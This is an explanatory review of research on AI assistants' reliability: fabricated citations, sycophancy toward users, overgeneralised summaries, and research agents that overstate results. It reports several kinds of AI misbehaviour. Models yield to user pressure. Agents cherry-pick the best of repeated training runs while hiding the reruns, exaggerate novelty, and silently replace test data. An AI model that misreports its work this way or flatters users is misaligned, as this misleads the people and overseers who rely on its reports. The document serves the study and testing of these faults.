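In pretraining, a model learns which statements are likely to appear in text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A language model can do the sorting as well, by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that

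$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are errors, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly when half are valid and half are errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. If the last two terms are negligible, a model that sorts 10% of statements wrongly must produce errors at least 20% of the time.

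Their standard example is birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the model can't infer the date from any pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. DOIs and PubMed numbers are similar, because you can infer little or nothing about them from an article's title. That may be why GPT-4o got the DOI wrong more often than any other detail.

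The second part of the argument is that later training and testing reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who select models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

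The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering is worth −3 points on average at 60% confidence and 0.5 points at 95%, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A model tuned to this rule would omit a reference it was only 60% sure of.

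Kalai and colleagues concede that their pretraining result doesn't show that errors are unavoidable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes none. They also concede that their framework treats a response with one falsehood as no less wrong than one with fifty, which makes it a poor fit for long reports.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory counted a statement as a hallucination if it lay outside the range of documents the training text came from, whether or not it was true. A correct reference to an article published last week could therefore count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this by allowing any set of statements to be defined as errors. It assumes that the training text contains only valid statements, but mistakes in the text would presumably make the model's errors more frequent.

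A more serious gap is that the claim about scoring is untested. Kalai and colleagues show that common benchmarks reward guessing, but they don't show that this causes deployed models to guess, or that new scoring would stop them. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, and count the references each invents. The experiments with proper scoring rules described earlier are encouraging, because changing the reward made forecasts better calibrated, but they did not involve citations.

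The argument also explains fabricated citations better than unsupported ones. The model that cited an eye study for a vaccine result had the right trial in its text, so it wasn't guessing about the evidence. A benchmark that grades only the final answer doesn't check citations, so careless ones could persist even if it penalised guessing.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

Access to search prevents most fabricated citations, because the assistant can copy a reference from a search result instead of composing one from memory. In the cardiology reviews, only 0.6% of the faulty references were fabrications, or fewer than two in every thousand references overall. By contrast, *GhostCite* found that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations when asked for references, and that the rate rose to nearly 99% for publications from 2025. This rise is expected if the models rely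 on memory, since the newest papers appear least often in their training text.

Search helps only if the model uses it. In Jeong's audit, GLM-5.1 had access to the same databases as the other models, yet about 15% of its citations did not exist. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers, which, according to the model's output, came from its training knowledge. On one set of harder questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 answered more than 60% of the time without using any tool. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search returns no clear answer, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

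Models can also copy references incorrectly. In the cardiology reviews, 77% of the faulty references had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of links were dead and had no record in the archive. Some of those pages may have existed without being archived, so the true share of invented links could be lower. Research agents had a higher rate of such links than models with simple search, 10.7% against 4.8%, but the difference was due to one product. Google's agent had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems.

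Unsupported claims are the largest remaining problem, and more searching may increase them. Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 make between 2 and 150 tool calls per report. As the number of calls rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude, while nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models lose track of which information came from which source. The scoring method could also account for part of the fall, because it penalizes sentences that combine several pages, and models may write more of these when they have read more pages.

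Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to their source by comparing what each component of an agent received with what it produced. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one component extracts passages from single web pages, another turns the findings into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Only 3.8% of the extracted passages were faulty, compared with 70.8% of sentences in the notes. But most of the faulty notes never reached the report, and the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of the report's errors were statements the material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

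The other two agents failed differently. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal numbers of its notes instead of the sources, a software fault that a developer can fix without changing the model. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source, and a better scaffold alone is less likely to fix that.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two fixes on AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator the original passages instead of the notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%. Adding an instruction not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so neither gain is certain, but the instruction is easy to try.

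### How accurate automated checks are

Checking whether links work is the easiest part of citation checking to automate. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that tests a link and, if it is dead, searches a web archive for it. When models could use the tool to correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links the tool had flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment.

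Checking whether a reference matches its identifier also works well. Shin and colleagues tested an automated checker on 270 references that experts had already judged, and it caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones. It wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound references (a specificity of 98.6%), so 95% of its warnings were right.

That percentage depends on how common faulty references are. If only 10 of 1,000 references were faulty, the same checker would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 14 sound ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Invented references are rarer still in published papers, so a journal that rejected every flagged manuscript would mainly punish innocent authors. The checker is more useful for choosing which references a person should look up.

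A model without such a method may be bad at checking citations. In *GhostCite*, models asked to judge whether citations were valid were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than a coin toss.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder. *GANDR* (2026) compared an automated audit of 148 claims from legal answers with the verdicts of two annotators trained in law. The audit found 87.5% of the claims that the annotators questioned, and 80% of its warnings were justified. In a report with 40 doubtful claims, a checker with these rates would miss 5 and flag about 9 sound ones. The audit probably misses more in practice, because the annotators saw only the claims that the software had extracted from the answers. Hirsch and colleagues' checker agreed with human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences, though it had to choose among several kinds of error rather than just pass or fail each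 sentence.

Agreement between two AI judges doesn't show that they are right either. Jeong's judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.755 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a preliminary check, a human reader without medical training agreed with them much less, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.51, and flagged fewer citations. Jeong therefore treats the 15.9% as provisional until medical experts have reviewed a sample.

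Ordinary bugs can distort an audit more than any of this. Jeong's first version counted a record as missing whenever a database rejected a request because of rate limits, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold. Another bug reduced about 11% of the claims to fragments of a reference, and the judge marked these as unsupported because there was no claim to assess. Checking a few dozen flagged citations by hand would expose either bug within an hour or two.

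## Agreement with what the user already believes

A report can cite real sources that support every sentence and still mislead if the assistant searched mainly for evidence that the user was right. This is a form of sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants by more than the user's view justifies as evidence.

The last part of that definition matters because users often have information that a model lacks. If a banker working on OpenAI's share offering expects the company to file its Form S-1 on time, a forecaster should raise its probability of an on-time filing, and that change is right even if the filing is later delayed. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support available when the model answers, because the model has no way to tell which claims will turn out to be true.

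### A paired test

Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 40% chance of filing in time. In one version of the prompt, the user adds that they follow technology listings closely and would put the chance at 80%. In another, the user mentions a stranger who follows these listings just as closely and puts it at 80%. The forecast rises to 60% in the first version and to 45% in the second.

The evidence is the same in both versions, so the forecasts should be too. The stranger's opinion accounts for 5 of the 20 points (0.20 in log odds), and the other 15 are excess (0.61 in log odds).

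Both versions contain the figure 80%, so anchoring on it should affect them equally, as should a general lean towards Yes. The tester doesn't need to know whether OpenAI files, so they can run the test on the day a model comes out. As with other changes of wording, each version needs several runs. A user who believes 10% is also worth testing, because a model might agree with optimists more readily than with pessimists.

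The test can't detect a forecaster that is too easily swayed by anyone's opinion. If the forecast rises to 60% in both versions, the excess is zero, but the rise may still be too large. Checking this requires a separate estimate of how much the opinion should have moved the forecast.

### What human raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a famous poem. When users suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the researchers told Claude 1.3 that they didn't think its answer was right and asked whether it was sure, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

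Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in a dataset made for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people had picked the better of two answers. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then estimated with a statistical model how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers. As the researchers selected more strongly for answers that scored highly on a model of these preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

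Two papers from November 2026 suggest that human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than they seem to. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where the user deserved agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Much of it was already present after pretraining and imitation of example answers, and training on preferences often changed little. The four most sycophantic datasets all consisted of example answers.

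Commercial models may differ, because their developers use different data. Still, a developer's claim that it has cleaned up its preference data is weak evidence that a new model won't flatter its users.

### Giving way when challenged

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (*SycEval*, 2025) challenged the answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The mildest challenge only contradicted the answer. Stronger ones added a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. Fanous and colleagues classed 58.19% of 15,345 responses as sycophantic.

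That figure counts every change between a right and a wrong answer, in either direction. The model went from wrong to right in 43.52% of the responses and from right to wrong in 14.66%, so about three-quarters of the changes labeled sycophantic were improvements. *FIGS* (2026) argues that correcting a mistake after a valid challenge should not share a label with yielding to pressure.

The 14.66% is a share of all responses, including those where the first answer was wrong, so it understates how often models abandoned right answers. If half of the first answers were right, the models abandoned about 29% of those right answers. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because a model without search can't easily tell an invented citation from a real one, and a real one would deserve some weight.

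An objection without reasons can still be useful if it makes a model check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of such objections depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers again. Models that had room to reason could use the objection to correct themselves. A tester who allows only a one-word reply may therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is in normal use.

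Models differ widely in how well they resist pressure. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems, each with a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong. Models confirmed between 46.5% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 98.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) of the solutions. Weaker models sometimes rejected a solution because they couldn't solve the problem, so the clearest cases of sycophancy are those in which a model rejected a correct solution to a problem it had solved on its own.

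Users who disagree with a forecast often repeat themselves. The first objection may be evidence that they know something, but repeating it adds almost nothing. If a forecaster raises the odds of a filing by half each time the user insists that it will happen, its forecast goes from 40% to 50%, then 60%, then 69%, although the user has given no new reason. SycEval doesn't isolate this effect because each challenge added something to the last. A test could isolate it by repeating the same sentence three times.

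### Accepting a false premise

Users also reveal their beliefs through the questions they ask. Someone who asks why OpenAI delayed its filing assumes that it did, and an assistant that accepts this assumption may write a well-sourced explanation of a delay that never happened.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested this with mathematics. They took problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model alter them into plausible but false statements, which a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then checked and refined. The researchers asked ten models to prove 504 of these statements. GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 29.0% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2%.

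Some of this may not be sycophancy, since a model may fail to notice that a statement is false because the mathematics is too hard. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the true version and 47.7% when it couldn't. When Petrov and colleagues edited conversations so that the model seemed to have proposed the false theorem itself, models accepted it even more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points. A habit of taking a task's premise for granted fits both results better than a wish to please the user, which doesn't explain that increase.

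Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first reduced its rate by 34.1 points, so the model could often detect the error when asked to look for it. Training a small model on examples of good behaviour helped less, reducing its rate from 55.6% to 51.0%.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder version that the same group later built from recent research papers. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. Mathematical ability doesn't explain all of these differences, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost the same share of ordinary research questions (67.0% and 66.4%). The score nearly doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

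### Searching for agreement

An assistant that can search can also agree with the user by looking for evidence on only one side. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this in small fictional worlds, where models could not rely on memory and the researchers knew which documents supported which answer. Each model could make up to eight calls to search or open documents. In one condition, the user proposed a wrong answer before the search began.

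The table shows, in percentage points, how much this reduced accuracy and how much less often the search results included any document that contradicted the user. A negative number means an increase.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
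| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the contrary evidence. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found it as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Better search instructions might help the GPT-5.6 models but are less likely to help a model that already has the evidence. When Xiao and Yu told models to seek contrary evidence or read both sides, some opened more contrary evidence but became less accurate.

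These worlds are much simpler than the web. Each had at most 29 documents, typically of fewer than 20 words, so a real search leaves more room both to miss evidence and to find it by accident. The experiment also doesn't separate sycophancy from ordinary trust in the prompt or from a tendency to confirm any starting hypothesis. Adding a condition that attributes the wrong answer to a stranger would help separate them.

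Selective search is hard to notice in a finished report because every statement in it may be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased sampling of evidence. Suppose there are ten independent articles, five for a conclusion and five against, and each one for it doubles the odds while each one against it halves them. A reader who starts at 50% and reads all ten should stay at 50%. If the assistant reports all five favourable articles but only one of the others, the odds rise by a factor of 16 and the reader ends up at 94%.

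The citation checks in the previous section would not catch this, because they compare each claim with its source and don't cover the sources the assistant left out. *DeepTRACE* (2025) adds a simple check that counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided if the answer lacks either statements in favour or statements against. An answer can pass with a single sentence on the other side. The check would be more sensitive if a tester counted the statements on each side and compared reports written for users with opposite views.

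### How much of the shift is due to the user

Most of these experiments lack the stranger condition from the paired test. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) included one in *BASIL*. They asked six models for probabilities in three kinds of task, including forecasting how a conversation, such as a negotiation, would end. They then added a sentence stating that either "I" or a person with a randomly chosen first name believed in a particular outcome.

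With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the named person's belief slightly lowered the log odds, while the user's belief raised them to 0.624 above that level. This difference is close to the excess in the paired test above. It was much smaller in the two commercial models, at 0.075 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's average shifts would move a forecast of 40% to about 48% for the named person's belief and 50% for the user's. Most of its shift toward the user's belief therefore also occurred when the belief was someone else's. Even the rise to 48% is hard to justify, since the prompt contained no information about what the named person knew.

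Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each forecast was from the one Bayes' rule implied, given the model's own estimates of the evidence. Adding the user's belief usually increased this error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. For GPT-4o-mini, the typical error rose by 9.7 percentage points in the first case and fell by 10.4 in the second. Averaged over all cases, the error hardly changed, so a tester who looks only at average error could miss a strong tendency to agree with the user.

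Direct tests of sycophancy in forecasting are rare. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tested older models on forecasts about conversations and found that users' suggestions biased these forecasts more than they biased answers to factual questions. Conversations are a narrow subject, but the result is worrying for forecasts of public events, which are also uncertain.

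Tests of policy analysis are scarce too, although several papers come close:

- *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and varied only the identity of the person asking.
- *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had models explain policies the US government could adopt, then asked users how closely the explanations reflected their own political views.
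- *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested whether models adapt to politically loaded terms, slanted premises and details about the user's life.

These designs measure political positions and explanations. A minister's adviser would also want to know whether an assistant's estimate of how many jobs a tariff would eliminate depends on the user's politics. The paired test could detect this dependence even if nobody knew the right number.

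Shapira and colleagues ran the most useful comparison on current models. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which is the excess that the paired test is meant to detect. But they followed a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

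Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models adopt a user's mistake to please someone. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference to how often the models adopted the mistake. The models may have doubted the instruction, although the researchers checked that they understood it. This evidence suggests that the problem comes more from giving too much weight to claims in the prompt than from seeking approval.

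### Resisting valid correction

Suppressing sycophancy may also make a model less willing to accept useful suggestions, if sycophancy is partly an excess of that willingness. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a suggestion from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion much less often (27% versus 98%).

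Opus may have been more confident in its first answers. To rule that out, the researchers also changed the behaviour of individual models, for example by instructing them not to defer to the user. As a model followed users less, it also followed trustworthy sources less. In open models, disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable corrections.

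Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a right answer when a user pushed back without evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama 3.1 8B give way 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also made the model less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a genuine reference note, with the correction rate falling 53.7 points from about 80%.

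This training doesn't always do damage. On questions about little-known people and works, it made Llama 3.1 both firmer under pressure and better at using evidence. Training on examples of both behaviours at once also helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. This is less clearly a fault, because the user in the test was unsure and suggested the right answer without giving a reason, which looks the same to the model as a wrong suggestion. A good model would respond by checking its work, so its acceptance rate should be compared with its rate for equally tentative suggestions that are wrong. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures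 this as "correction selectivity", the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

It also matters whether the user states a preference or a belief. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to give the same answer with and without a remark such as "I like answer A". Liking an answer is not evidence that it is right, so the model should ignore the remark. But if a model learns to ignore informed beliefs as well, it will keep its forecast at 40% even after the banker states their belief.

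A tester can check for both faults by adding another version of the paired test in which the user supplies strong evidence. The table gives invented results for three forecasters.

| Added to the prompt | Sound | Sycophantic | Overcorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| An informed stranger believes 80% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| An equally informed user believes 80% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
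| The user pastes the regulator's notice of the filing | 99% | 99% | 60% |

Without the last row, the overcorrected forecaster would get a perfect score on the sycophancy test, because it gives the same answer whether the opinion comes from the user or the stranger.

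## Research reports that claim more than the evidence shows

An assistant can mislead a user by claiming more than its source shows, even when the user has no opinion for it to agree with. Suppose it finds a study (invented here) in which 40 large technology companies that listed between 2019 and 2021 took a median of ten weeks from S-1 filing to first day of trading. It then tells an investor that technology companies take ten weeks to list, turning a result about 40 large companies over three years into a general rule. A quick citation check would miss the error because the source exists and contains the figure.

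An assistant can also overstate its own results. If it analysed the dates in ten ways and reported only the most striking answer, a reader would have no source to compare the report with and would have to look for the evidence in the assistant's code and logs.

### Summaries broader than their sources

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on texts from leading journals. They collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. They classed a text's conclusions as generalised if they included any of these features:

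- a generic, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members the result covers ("technology companies take ten weeks to list")
- the present tense, which extends a result beyond the sample studied ("take" instead of "took")
- a recommendation ("investors should allow ten weeks").

They used the original text as the standard and did not assess whether its conclusions were justified, so a faithful summary of an exaggerated paper would pass.

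Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the share for summaries written by six models under three prompts: a simple request for a summary, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
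| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain one, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.85). If 25% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, that ratio would mean 62% of the models' summaries did, about two and a half times the experts' rate.

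The measure also counts some harmless changes of tense as generalised conclusions. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion exactly equals the number that changed from past to present tense, under every prompt, so the headline rate for these models is in effect a count of tense changes. DeepSeek, for example, wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, where the abstract had "was associated". Other changes could affect treatment. Llama 3.3 described the drug dulaglutide as an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes, but the abstract reported only that two specific weekly doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks.

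Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, among other remedies, that developers make models summarise results in the past tense. That would improve the score, but a summary such as "dulaglutide was an effective and safe option" still leaves out the doses, the comparison and the 26 weeks. A tester would learn more by listing the limits stated in the original and counting how many the summary keeps.

How much this matters depends on who reads the summary. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch replies to the study that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. A member of the public may reasonably want to know what a trial means for patients now. But *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently, so a layperson may draw a broader conclusion from a sentence that an expert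 reads with the usual caution.

### Asking for accuracy, and newer models

The accuracy prompt made generalised conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it roughly doubled the odds of one, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.3 times. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. An obvious test would be to compare the prompt with a positive instruction, such as "keep every limit on who took part and for how long".

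Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change this setting.

Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, but the trend was uneven. With the simple prompt, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 34% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) and 65% (ChatGPT-4o), before falling to 41% (ChatGPT-4.5). Anthropic's rose from 19% for Claude 2 to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts. Part of the trend may exist because the researchers used developer interfaces for the older models in this comparison and ordinary websites, which may add their own instructions, for most of the newer ones. All ten models date from early 2025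 or before, so the results can't show whether the models of late 2026 are better or worse.

### A failed search presented as proof

An assistant that runs its own experiments can overstate a negative result as easily as a positive one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would any submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

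The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a way to detect when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, using signals from inside the model. It tried a few signals, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In Nguyen's experience these particular signals don't work, so the experiments may well have been right, but they are weak evidence about signals the agent never tried.

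The agent recommended a different alarm, which beat two established ones on artificially altered data. On data that had changed naturally, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance), and the paper did not compare it with the other two.

Nguyen nevertheless praised the paper's honesty and its thorough account of its limitations. A report can apparently list all its weaknesses and still draw a conclusion that ignores them. The agent had consulted an AI reviewer, which objected that a failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". Both agents tended to answer such objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they needed to run a better experiment. The other paper was so heavily hedged that its reviewer, David Africa, found it hard to tell what the agent had done.

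The agents also gave too much weight to favourable reviews. One automated tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though their other AI reviewers were far more critical. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' code and the record of every model call, and found no experiment or data that the final papers hid or misrepresented. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and had their own preferred approach to each question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that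 AI will soon improve itself explosively. These biases probably matter little to the judgment that a few failed signals don't support a general conclusion, because the mismatch is plain.

### The best of many runs

Agents misreported their work in a test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

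When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so the best of several runs usually scores higher than the method's average. Suppose a new method scores the same as the old one on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of five runs will beat the old method's average by about 1.2 points, and the best of ten by about 1.5. Averaging all ten runs would remove the spurious gain.

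According to the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but a reader who relies on the write-up is misled either way.

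Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work that, according to the models' own reasoning, the methods drew on. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding that paper's method. It did not mention the paper, although it had searched the code for the method's name.

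GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in the two studies. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with Sol, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Epoch's task had a score to beat, which may have encouraged Sol to chase lucky runs. This is only a guess, because the scaffolds and research questions also differed, but it is a good reason to test an assistant on tasks with and without such a score before trusting its reports.

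### Flaws introduced by the research system

Some of these flaws come from the scaffold. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The rates below describe systems running on models that are now old, but the test designs would work on any successor.

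Selective reporting was the clearest fault. Researchers normally fit a method to training data, choose between versions with validation data, and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. This change would not have affected a sound selection step. But the AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the candidate with the worst training and validation results to picking it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. Both systems pass test scores to the step that selects the winner, so a developer could largely fix this by withholding the scores from that step.

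Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether two AI research systems were training on test data. Even a perfect method should then reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy. Neither system had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. In those runs, it had replaced the data with a smaller or invented set, and its papers did not always disclose this.

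The systems' other choices were more arbitrary than self-serving. Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid measures of accuracy and altered the data so that one would show worse results. When the shape-based measure came first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it showed the worse result. When asked to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets when the prompt included the best earlier scores, with the easiest group's share of its choices rising from 18% to 47%.

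### Checking the report and checking the work

Luo and colleagues then measured how much access to a project's code and logs helps a checker detect flaws. For each of four flaws, they gathered 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for it. In one condition the model received only the paper, and in the other it also received the code and logs.

| Flaw | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
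|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time. The study's design partly guaranteed the lower score. Training on test data did not occur naturally, so the researchers inserted it by editing code and logs. If the text of the paper stayed the same, it contained nothing for the model to find. The same would be true in practice, because a mistake in the code doesn't change the text of the paper.

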